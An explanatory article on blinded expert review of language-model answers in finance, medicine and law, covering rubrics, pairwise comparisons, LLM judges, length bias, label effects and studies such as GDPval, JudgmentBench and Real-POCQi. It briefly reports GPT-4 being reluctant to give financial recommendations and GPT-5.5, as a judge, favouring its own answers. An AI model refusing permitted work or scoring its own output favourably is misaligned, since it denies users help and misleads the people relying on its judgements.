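# Blinded expert review of language model answers in specialised fields

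## What blinded expert review is and why specialised fields use it

Blinded expert review is a way of evaluating language models in which experts judge answers without knowing which model or person wrote them. The reviewers, who may be hedge fund managers, clinical pharmacologists or tax lawyers, must have trained or worked in the field the questions come from. Researchers use the method to compare models with each other, and often with human professionals, on questions for which nobody can write a satisfactory answer key.

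Author labels are worth hiding because they change ratings. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large sample of online participants rated replies to patients' questions as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. Chatbot replies presented as a physician's received the highest empathy ratings.

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then tune it on sample responses or people's ratings of its output so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued in *LIMA* (2023) that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge in the first stage, and that tuning mostly teaches format and style.

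A domain-specific model has had extra training on material from one field. In *InvestLM*, Yang, Tang and Tam (2023) tuned LLaMA-65B, a general model from Meta, on 1,335 finance examples from sources such as professional exam questions, company filings, textbooks and an online forum for quantitative finance. If Zhou and colleagues are right, this kind of tuning can make a model sound like an analyst without adding much financial knowledge, and only someone who knows finance can tell the difference.

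Professional questions often have more than one good answer, so an answer key that accepts only one would mark other good answers wrong. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) collected 230 requests that real users had made to financial AI systems. They wrote no model answers because many of the requests call for assumptions or trade-offs and allow several defensible conclusions. The same problem arises in medicine when, for example, a runner who has a lump and a headache after hitting his head on a metal bar asks whether he needs a doctor. One competent reply lists the warning signs that should send him to an emergency room within the next day, while another tells him to get examined regardless. Two good lawyers can likewise disagree about whether a client should settle.

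### Three ways of marking, two kinds of marker

The oldest way to mark an answer is to compare it with a reference answer, which is treated as correct. This suits questions with a single right answer, such as what a company's revenue was last year, but even then the reference answer can be wrong. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) rechecked the model answers that had failed against its human-written answer key, and had to correct the key. Annotators tended to mistake one division's figures for the whole company's, or to find half of a table and miss the header on the previous page.

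A rubric is a list of criteria, fixed in advance, that a marker uses to score an answer. Each question in *AgenticFinBench* has its own rubric. Positive criteria add up to 100 points: 20 for completing the task, 35 for explanation and reasoning, 30 for evidence and accuracy, and 15 for scope. Negative criteria subtract 12, 25 or 80 points depending on the fault's severity, and the two more serious kinds also cap the total. A rubric allows different conclusions because it can give points for a recommendation supported by argument without specifying what the recommendation should be. Its weakness is that someone has to decide beforehand what a good answer contains.

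In a pairwise comparison, the marker sees two answers to the same question and judges which is better, often with the option of a tie, so nobody has to define quality in advance. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a large scale at OpenAI. Experts from 44 occupations ranked unlabelled work by models and professionals, which included spreadsheets and slide decks as well as text.

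Any of these can go to an expert or to an LLM judge, which is a language model used to score or compare other models' answers. The main reason to use an LLM judge is to save expert time. A single comparison in *GDPval* took an expert over an hour on average. Clinicians on *MedArena* (2026), a website where doctors compare models' answers to their own medical questions, averaged two and a half minutes per pair. *AgenticFinBench* scores 4,140 responses, so an LLM judge applies the rubrics and blinded financial experts check a sample of its decisions. Much current expert review is likewise used to check whether an LLM judge is reliable.

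Ordinary users are cheaper to recruit than experts, but they are a poor substitute for them in specialised fields. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which 64 participants received investment advice from language models with different personas. Participants reported greater satisfaction with the extroverted advisers and more emotional trust in them, even though these advisers gave worse advice.

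### One review from start to finish

Yang and colleagues print one of their questions in full. The reviewer reads a news item about the American railroad company CSX, whose earnings per share had matched analysts' estimates but failed to beat them for the first time in five years. Shipments of several key products had also fallen. The question is whether an investor should buy, hold or sell stocks in the sector.

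Problems can start with the question. This one covers a whole industry although the news concerns only one company, so a careful expert might object to it before reading any answer. More generally, thirty questions that a research team made up may differ greatly from the ones clients ask.

The reviewer then sees two answers, marked only A and B. InvestLM's is a short paragraph that recommends holding. GPT-4's gives reasons for buying, holding and selling, and leaves the choice to depend on the reader's tolerance for risk. (Of the two other models, GPT-3.5 gave no recommendation, and Claude-2 advised holding while perhaps trimming the position.) The share price six months later would not show which answer was better, because sound advice can lose money. At this step, the reviewer may still work out the source from an answer's style, length, format or content, which is called unblinding. For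 example, GPT-4's answer, unlike InvestLM's, begins with a statement that it comes from an AI language model.

The reviewer then decides whether A is significantly better, B is significantly better, or neither is. One reviewer might prefer A for its directness, while another might find the same directness overconfident. Reviewers can also miss a factual error in a fluent paragraph, or favour an answer for its length. If the form shows an earlier verdict, the reviewer may lean towards it, an effect called anchoring. This risk arises wherever experts reassess existing results, as they did in *UCFE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

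A second expert judges the same pair alone and chooses B. The researchers can ask a third person to decide, average the verdicts, or report the split. A deciding vote may hide a real and informative disagreement. Agreement does not prove quality either, since two people choosing among three options will sometimes agree by chance.

Finally, the researchers count each model's wins, losses and ties over many questions and convert them into a win rate or an Elo score, a rating whose differences predict win rates. Small choices, such as how to count ties, affect the result. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues counted ties as successes in their headline result, that 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model they tested, was as good as or better than a human professional's.

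### Two studies from 2023

The method took roughly this form in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when general chatbots first wrote well enough to make the comparison interesting. In the InvestLM study, an early example from finance, Yang and colleagues wrote 30 questions about markets and investment and collected one answer to each from InvestLM, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-2. Six financial experts, including hedge fund managers and analysts, compared InvestLM's answer with each rival's, with the two labelled "Response A" and "Response B". They rated InvestLM as comparable to or better than the two GPT models, but mostly preferred Claude-2 to it.

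Agreement among the experts was 72.5%. To calculate this, the researchers compared each expert's verdict with the majority verdict for the same comparison. An expert scored one point for a match, half a point if only one of the two verdicts was a tie, and zero otherwise. For example, if all six experts judge a pair and four choose A, one calls a tie and one chooses B, the majority verdict is A and the score is (4 + ½) / 6, or 75%.

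Zhou and colleagues, who devised the rule, applied it to pairs of annotators instead of to a majority. The same six votes contain 15 pairs, of which six match, five include exactly one tie and four clash. This gives 8½ / 15, or 57%. The majority version gives a higher score in this example, partly because each expert's own vote helps form the majority that the expert is scored against. In Zhou and colleagues' study, crowd workers judging general-purpose prompts reached 82% under the pairwise version. The financial experts therefore agreed with each other less than lay people did on everyday questions, but the questions and models also differed, so finance may not be the whole explanation.

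Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, and it preferred InvestLM to Claude-2, while the experts had leaned towards Claude-2. The experts and GPT-4 had different instructions, although the main text of the paper describes them as the same, so the disagreement does not necessarily show a gap between human and machine judgement. The experts' form defined a better response as "more accurate, concise and logical". GPT-4's prompt left out accuracy, favoured answers that state a view directly, and told the model to ignore the risk of specific buy or sell suggestions. The researchers made this adjustment because GPT-4 was reluctant to give financial recommendations. Both sets of instructions favoured brevity, and InvestLM's answers were often the shorter ones.

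The better-known study that year came from medicine. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and put each one to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They removed phrases that gave ChatGPT away, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", shuffled the physician and ChatGPT replies, and labelled them "response 1" and "response 2". Three health professionals from a team of five read each pair, chose the better reply, and rated both for quality of information and empathy on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the three sets of ratings, reasoning that there was no true score to check them against.

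The reviewers preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Its mean quality score was 4.13, against 3.26 for the physicians, and its mean empathy score was 3.65, against 2.15. Its replies were also four times as long, averaging 211 words against 52. Length seems to account for part of the preference, because it fell to 62.0% when Ayers and colleagues kept only the longest quarter of the physicians' replies. The reviewers were also coauthors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues list among its limitations.

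The comparison was also weak because the human answers were a few lines typed by volunteers on a forum. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, a more recent study of similar material, had assessors rate Reddit replies on ten criteria. On nine of the ten, at least 45% of the ratings for replies tagged as a physician's were negative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than 90% positive ratings on nine. This supports the direction of the 2023 result for Reddit replies.

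### Preferred, correct, useful

Which answer experts prefer, which is correct, and which is useful in practice are separate questions, though readers of such studies tend to conflate them. In the data of Ayers and colleagues, reviewers' preferences did not always match even their own quality ratings. All three reviewers preferred the chatbot's reply to the runner with the head injury, yet they gave the physician's reply a higher mean score for quality, 4.67 against 4.33. For a question about a lingering cough, the chatbot scored higher on both quality and empathy, but two of the three reviewers preferred the physician's reply for reasons the two scales did not capture.

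That study did not assess correctness as a separate item. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) borrowed much of its design and added a direct question about factual errors. It used 70 queries about drug treatment, nearly all from physicians, that the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School had received in 2023. The chatbot was again GPT-3.5, a very old model by the time of publication. This time the three reviewers preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. The reversal makes sense because the centre's staff typically spend between half an hour and two hours on a reply, and a senior physician approves it.

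Here too, an answer could be preferred without being correct. The most experienced reviewer, a specialist with 23 years of practice, preferred the physician's answer every time, but found wrong information in 12 of the physicians' answers as well as 39 of the chatbot's. (Some of the 12 "errors" were omissions.) A resident with four years of practice found wrong information in only 23 of the same chatbot answers, so the number of errors found depends on the reviewer. *MedArena* also warns that persuasive but incorrect answers could win its clinicians' votes too often.

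Some evaluations therefore check facts separately. *AgenticFinBench* scores answers with a rubric and also audits each factual claim against outside evidence. One answer, from the model Kimi K3, reported that shares in the toy maker Pop Mart had risen 16.6% for the year, but the retrieved prices implied a fall of about 17%. A reader following the argument might miss such an error. The system that ranked first on the rubric alone lost 7.58 points to the audit's deductions and dropped to fourth.

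The usefulness of an answer depends on what happens when people work with it. Ayers and colleagues had suggested that chatbots could draft replies for physicians to edit. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this at UC San Diego Health. The two studies share one author. Fifty-two physicians received AI drafts in their inboxes and were compared with 70 colleagues who did not. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% more time reading each message, their replies were 17.9% longer, and the time they spent replying did not change significantly. They still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept its opening sentence but wrote that an examination should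 come before any X-ray.

Later trials had similar results. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world started from the draft for 58% of messages, but the extra time they spent reading cancelled out the time they saved writing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025. Reviewers often rated the drafts as equal to or better than clinicians' own replies, but in live pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts, edited nearly all of those they did use, and did not consistently save time.

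## Choosing the experts, the questions and the form of judgement

Two recent blinded reviews differed greatly in what they asked experts to compare and how long a comparison took. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had American physicians compare AI answers to questions that other physicians had asked at work, producing a dataset called Real-POCQi. The median comparison took 127 seconds. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare finished pieces of work, and a comparison took more than an hour.

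### Who counts as an expert

The people who wrote GDPval's tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants passed. OpenAI then found additional experts from the same occupations to grade the work.

Real-POCQi required fewer qualifications of its reviewers but matched them to questions more closely. Any licensed, practising US physician could take part, and each saw questions in their own specialty, such as cardiology or kidney medicine. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the four tested systems, emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 finished the evaluation. Those 149 are 1.2% of the physicians contacted, and they may well be keener on AI than their colleagues.

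Matching reviewers closely to the specialty helps because reviewers outside it miss errors. In the drug-information study by Krichevsky and colleagues, the specialist reported wrong information in many more of the chatbot's answers than the resident did. Feng and colleagues think that matching improves judgements of accuracy most, and that it may harm judgements of clinical usefulness. A specialist can spot a wrong dose but may misjudge what a family doctor needs to know. *SurveyLens* (2026) also used matching, with academics comparing machine-written literature surveys only within their own discipline.

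### Where the questions come from

Real-POCQi's questions came from one week of traffic on OpenEvidence's platform, June 7 to 14, 2026. The sample included 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half of them with details about a patient. It excluded follow-up questions, queries in other languages, and requests for translation or paperwork. Claude Opus 4.6 then lightly reworded each question to remove anything that might identify a person. Of these questions, 620 from 30 specialties received at least one rating.

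Many of the questions are short and factual. One physician asked at what size a lung nodule counts as a mass, and another asked whether semaglutide is linked to a particular eye disease. Answers to some of these could be checked against a reference answer, so there is less reason to ask experts to compare answers here than for open-ended financial advice.

GDPval's tasks came from professionals' own past work. The team picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. One sector supplied only four, so the total was 44. Experts wrote 1,320 tasks, and other experts reviewed each one about five times, partly to check that someone else in the occupation could complete it from the material provided. The published comparisons use 220 of these tasks.

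This reviewing makes a task clearer than most real requests. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A review based on the polished prompts will therefore overrate a model that needs careful instructions.

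The choice of questions can also bias results against the models. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about spreadsheets, asked each professional to start from a workflow in which leading models had already failed them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but an accountant cannot use the resulting scores to estimate how often a model will fail in everyday work.

### How many answers, and how many judged twice

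Expert hours are limited, so researchers have to choose between covering more questions and having several people judge the same answer. GDPval did both. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At an hour each, the comparisons for one model would take one person about a working year. Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a given task for the first time. Doing the task from scratch took a professional 404 minutes, by the experts' estimates.

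The repeated judgements show how much the verdicts depend on the grader. Agreement between two experts on the same sample was 71% under the pairwise rule that Zhou and colleagues used, which gives half points for ties. Random voting would score at least 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts how badly GPT-5 had failed in cases where its work had lost to the human's. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

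Real-POCQi had fewer reviewers for each question. Each physician received up to 18 questions and completed 7.8 on average, for a total of 1,156 comparisons. That is fewer than two per question, divided among six possible pairs of systems and two ways of displaying the answers, so two physicians seldom compared the same pair of answers displayed in the same way.

When two physicians rated the same answers, they agreed between 74.1% and 76.9% of the time, depending on the quality they were rating. Feng and colleagues defined agreement more loosely than GDPval, which reported 71%. Their physicians used a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and any two ratings within one step of each other counted as agreement, so "about equal" agreed with a mild preference for either side. Two people picking among the five options at random would agree 52% of the time. Weighted kappa,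 which corrects for chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities and 0.09 for the fifth.

### Comparisons, scales and rubrics

The simplest form of judgement is a score for each answer on its own, say from one to five. Its main drawback is that some reviewers score more harshly than others, so an answer's score depends on who read it. In a pairwise comparison, the same person reads both answers, so a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can still agree on which is better. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings both ways and agreed more with each other when comparing than when scoring, for nearly every combination of painting type and quality.

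Feng and colleagues go further, writing that recent work has shown rubrics to be substantially less accurate than head-to-head comparisons, particularly in fields that demand high expertise. Their only source for this is *JudgmentBench* (2026), which is worth examining closely because its headline numbers are so lopsided.

Researchers from Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey took 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms do, such as drafting a closing checklist. For each task, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write one "excellent", one "good" and one "intermediate" answer, with the level applying to all six dimensions of quality, including precision, completeness and nuance. Fifty-one attorneys judged the answers. For each task, an attorney either scored the three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written or compared them in pairs.

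The researchers pooled the attorneys' verdicts on each task and measured how closely they reproduced the intended order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.74 for a rubric score.

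The gap is much smaller for individual judgements. Attorneys comparing two answers picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put the two in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling explains the difference between these figures and the correlations. With about 17 votes on each pair of levels per task, a two-to-one preference usually produces the right majority. A weak signal gains less from pooling, and if a rubric measures something other than the intended quality, adding more raters will not correct the order.

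A bigger problem is that the answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To test the effect of length, the researchers had 12 of the attorneys rejudge 300 pairs in which the weaker answer had been rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The attorneys preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewrite.

The researchers split the original advantage with a simple model. Let *Q* be the part due to quality and *L* the part associated with length, and suppose that reversing the lengths only reverses the sign of *L*:

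- before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0, so about two thirds of the advantage is associated with length. At equal length, attorneys would pick the excellent answer about 57% of the time, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. However, the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with lengths reversed. Some of *L* may be legitimate, since a longer memo can contain more useful analysis.

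The speed of the comparisons helps explain the preference for longer answers. The length gaps and ratios in the paper imply that the three answers to a typical task total very roughly 4,500 words, and three comparisons at the median pace take less than six minutes. Someone reading that fast is skimming, and length is one of the few things a skimmer can judge reliably.

The intended order may also not have been the right one. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a check, preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 cases. Attorneys with seven years of practice or less chose the intended winner about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with twenty years or more. The most senior group had only seven attorneys, but perhaps they disagreed with the prompt's criteria for good legal work.

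*JudgmentBench* is good evidence that comparisons are quick and that many of them together can recover a broad difference in quality. It is weak evidence that comparisons are more accurate, if accuracy means getting the law right, and it has no medical data. Feng and colleagues had sound reasons to use comparisons, but this claim overstates their source's findings.

### The case for rubrics

A comparison only shows how answers rate relative to each other. If both answers recommend a dangerous dose, the result is still a win for one or a tie, with no sign of the danger, whereas experts using a rubric can fail both.

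In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) adds that a rubric lets other people check the grade, because they can see which standard the marker used, how it applied to each part of the answer, and where they disagree. A bare preference gives no reasons, and no grade that would still hold if the answer were compared with different ones. Nagl also objects that the answers in *JudgmentBench* differed on all six dimensions at once. Real answers are more mixed. One memo may spot an issue that another misses but argue it badly, and a rubric records this kind of difference. Nagl concludes that comparisons suit leaderboards better than exams.

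Rubrics can make experts more consistent too. In a German mock exam that Nagl cites, grades for the same script spread over 2.94 points on an 18-point scale among graders with a marking scheme, and over 5.25 points among graders without one. In finance, *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) reports that experts applying rubrics to parts of financial models agreed on 89.4% of 460 cases.

The accuracy of a judgement depends heavily on who writes the rubric. In *RubricBench* (2026), two annotators judged which of two answers was better in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by a model. Good rubrics take a lot of time to write. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark in which each item, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time. A judge using an official rubric can still miss a fatal error. In a Polish study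 in the same review, an LLM judge using the exam committee's criteria gave three AI-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three, with scores between 8 and 37.

Researchers who let a model draft the rubric therefore need experts to check it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics and scores before they saw the automatic ones, which protects against anchoring. They then found the automatic grading acceptable or mainly acceptable in 96% of cases, although their own scores correlated with the automatic ones at only 0.54. Approval is a weaker test than independent scoring, because people will accept a grade that they would not have given themselves.

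The two forms can also be combined. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes how to derive new rubric criteria from comparisons between answers. In *SurveyLens*, experts compared the rubrics themselves, choosing among one for their field, a cross-disciplinary one and a generic one without knowing which was which. Comparisons are probably the better default if a study only aims to rank systems and the researchers control for length, but researchers need criteria to determine whether an answer is safe to use.

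### How GDPval moved from experts to rubrics

Cost has pushed later users of GDPval towards rubrics and automation. Patwardhan and colleagues released the tasks with an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. The grader was built on GPT-5 and agreed with experts less often when judging OpenAI's more capable models. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they needed internet access. The team still recommended using human experts.

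By May 2026 the public materials contained a second instrument. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes one GDPval task that comes with a 54-point rubric covering such things as headings, length, topics and citations. Other developers have since built on this kind of scoring:

- *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) used 201 of the tasks, leaving out 19 that involve media such as audio and video, and reported the official rubric score instead of the rate of wins and ties.
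- *WorkGenesis* (2026) used GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored each piece of work against a rubric, and the researchers averaged the two.
- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) introduced a Korean counterpart with 170 tasks from 58 occupations, also graded by rubric. The top score was 86.9, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

None of these numbers can be compared with the original 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, which came from experts comparing the model's work with professionals' work. Readers of a "GDPval score" today should check whether any expert looked at the work.

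### Separate qualities, ties and passing on a question

For each pair of answers, Real-POCQi's physicians judged separately which was more accurate, more clinically useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. Separate verdicts can reveal trade-offs, such as an answer that is thorough but wrong. They can also seem more informative than they are, because a reviewer who likes an answer overall may favour it on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect.

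The results show a hint of this. Two thirds of the physicians saw the answers without citations but still had to judge which had the more authoritative sources. They had little evidence beyond the occasional mention of a guideline in the text, yet OpenEvidence's lead among them was largest on source quality. Verifiability, which is also hard to judge without citations, had a kappa of 0.09.

GDPval instead asked experts for one overall ranking and a written justification. The researchers then sorted the justifications by theme. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. This method shows what mattered to the experts without setting criteria beforehand, but someone has to interpret their comments.

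Allowing ties greatly changes how a result reads. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the remaining 40%. Reporting only that OpenEvidence won three times as often would be accurate, but would hide that it won fewer than half of the comparisons. *JudgmentBench* forced attorneys to choose, so those who saw no difference between two answers still had to pick one.

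A tie should mean that two answers are equally good, not that the expert can't judge them. Real-POCQi's scale had no separate option for "I can't judge this". *JudgmentBench* let attorneys skip tasks outside their expertise. They never skipped the analysis of a set of trial documents, but they skipped 22.2% of the evaluations that involved summarising a credit agreement for a securities filing. They could not skip a method, however. If they had been free to avoid rubrics, those who still used them might have been unusually patient, which would have made the comparison between methods less reliable.

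### Calibration, reading time and a plan fixed in advance

Exam boards often hold a calibration round, in which all graders mark the same few scripts before the real marking starts. Nagl lists this among the standard safeguards in high-stakes testing, because graders can read the same criteria differently. A calibration round suits a rubric, where everyone is meant to apply one standard. The benefit is less obvious for open comparisons, because training physicians to prefer the same things would raise their agreement, but the study would reveal less about what physicians prefer. Feng and colleagues wanted reviewers to use their own clinical judgement.

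They excluded 18 ratings submitted in under ten seconds, but this minimum catches little beyond clicking through without reading. The two answers in the paper's sample comparison, on blood tests after weight-loss surgery, total more than 500 words. In the median time of 127 seconds, a physician could read both once at a normal pace and give five ratings, but could hardly look anything up. The accuracy ratings therefore mostly reflect whether an answer fits what the physician already knows.

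A higher minimum time would risk excluding sound judgements, since an expert may need only a moment to see that a drug is wrong for a patient. A threshold based on the length of the answers would be fairer than a fixed number of seconds.

The last safeguard is to decide how to analyse the data before seeing them. Feng and colleagues report 180 results, covering the four systems and five qualities under nine analyses. From so many, a team could nearly always find one that favoured its preferred system. Feng's team committed beforehand to a main analysis, which used only the physicians' real questions and the answers shown without citations. The statistician also did not see the systems' names until the analysis was done.

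### What the physicians preferred

The four systems were OpenEvidence, which is built for clinicians, and three general models with web search switched on: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. For each question, the software picked two of the systems at random and put their answers in random order.

The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A system that wins 45%, loses 20% and ties the rest scores +25. In the main analysis, OpenEvidence scored between +24.7 and +38.8 on the five qualities and was the only system ahead on all of them. GPT-5.5 came last on all five. The table gives the win differences for accuracy, with the checks Feng and colleagues ran.

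| Comparisons included | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without citations (main analysis) | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| With citations | +35.7 | −11.2 | −9.3 | −15.3 |
| System's answer was longer | +35.9 | +7.1 | +6.1 | +2.1 |
| System's answer was shorter | +17.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 | −23.2 |
| Reviewers with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 | −5.8 | −4.4 | −21.4 |
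| Reviewers without one | +22.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 | −16.2 |
| Questions from HealthBench | +14.1 | −9.1 | −2.9 | −8.0 |

Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, so brevity may explain much of why it came last. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead, because its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and it stayed ahead even when its answer was the shorter one.

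Showing citations widened OpenEvidence's lead, most of all on verifiability, where it rose from +26.2 to +59.7. OpenEvidence may cite better sources, but citation style can also reveal which system wrote an answer, so Feng and colleagues made this a secondary analysis. Physicians with an OpenEvidence account favoured it more strongly than those without one. Familiarity could therefore explain some of its lead, though not easily the +22.6 among those without an account.

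The three general models also judged the same pairs. They mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 notably favoured its own answers.

### When a contestant supplies the questions

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. None of the paper's authors is affiliated with the company, and they controlled the analysis. They published the questions, answers and ratings, so others can judge the answers again. Outsiders cannot, however, redraw the sample of questions or repeat the recruitment.

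Blinding the reviewers does not protect against a choice of questions that favours one product. OpenEvidence has tuned its product for the questions its users ask, and they probably ask the kinds it handles well. The best check in the study is the set of 187 questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark of health questions. OpenEvidence still led on all five qualities there, but its accuracy lead was +14.1 instead of +24.7. The estimates are too uncertain to show how much of the lead came from the choice of questions. It is reasonable to believe that these physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but the size of the gap is less certain.

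GDPval had a similar conflict of interest, since OpenAI ran it and entered its own models, but a competitor's model came first, which makes favouritism less of a worry.

The source of the questions might affect which tools do best. In the same month, Vishwanath and colleagues, whose study Feng and colleagues discuss, found the opposite result. General models outperformed specialised clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, on several qualities. Their questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, so in both studies the winner was the kind of tool that had originally been asked the questions. The studies also differed in their reviewers and scoring. Vishwanath and colleagues used 12 reviewers from one institution, who scored each answer separately on a four-point scale. Nobody has yet had the same reviewers judge answers to both sets of questions in the same format, which would show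 how much of the disagreement comes from the questions.

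## Hiding which model wrote an answer, and testing whether it stayed hidden

Blinding is worth the effort only if knowing the source would change the verdict. The cleanest way to test this is to show people the same texts under different labels. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation, had GPT-4 write its own version in each of those styles, and asked 556 people which of the two passages matched the style better.

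People who saw only the letters A and B chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. The figure was 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The passages were the same in all three conditions and the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the labels almost certainly caused the 13.7 percentage point gap between correct and swapped labels. Someone who ran only the version with correct labels would have concluded that readers liked the two authors about equally, whereas blinded readers slightly preferred GPT-4.

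The labels affected language models more than they affected people. Thirteen models did the same task, and their choices shifted by 34.3 points, so LLM judges need blinding too. The shift was about as large when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame can't explain the models' shift. Literary style is probably an extreme case because it has no right answer, and a label should matter less when an expert can recognise an error such as a wrong dose.

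### Do labels change what physicians think?

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an MIT study later published in *NEJM AI*, suggests that physicians rate a model's answers lower when they know a model wrote them. The researchers collected 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Three physicians who knew the source of each answer gave GPT-3 significantly lower marks than the doctors for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who rated the same answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference on any of the three.

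This is weaker evidence than a swapped label, because the researchers did not assign physicians to the two groups at random. A harsh group would have marked down both kinds of answer, so severity alone does not explain the result, but the order of work might. The three unblinded physicians rated GPT-3's answers first, in a round meant to sort accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and rated the doctors' answers later. They may have been looking for errors in the first batch and reading the second more generously.

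The same team also ran a label experiment with 100 members of the public. They told each person that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of the true source. The labels made little difference to most ratings. The clearest exception was trust. People found GPT-3's accurate answers more trustworthy when they believed a doctor had written them, but the "doctor" label had no comparable effect on its inaccurate answers.

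Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, found no evidence that knowing an answer came from a language model changed physicians' ratings. At a teaching hospital affiliated with Ben-Gurion University in Israel, physicians rated 75 answers that they knew came from language models and 75 model answers whose source they did not know. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both conditions, with a p-value of 0.90. This result does not show that the two conditions were equal.

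The unblinded and blinded stages differed in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test blinding. In the unblinded stage, each physician put five clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, with up to ten questions per dilemma, and decided when to stop. In the blinded stage, each physician submitted five new dilemmas. Trained researchers prompted the models and gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style.

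Physicians who steer the conversation themselves can press for the information they need. In the unblinded stage, 99% of the cited sources were relevant to the case, compared with 86% in the blinded stage. Better answers might have raised the unblinded scores about as much as prejudice against AI lowered them, leaving the medians equal.

The 150 ratings came from only five physicians, each from a different department, so they reflect those physicians' habits. The team calculated that the study could reliably detect a difference of about half a point if ratings had a standard deviation of one point. Many plausible label effects are smaller than that. The physicians also knew that a human researcher had written one of the four answers to each blinded dilemma, so they had a reason to guess which one. To isolate the effect of blinding, the team would have had to show physicians identical answers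 and vary only the label.

### What each step of blinding costs

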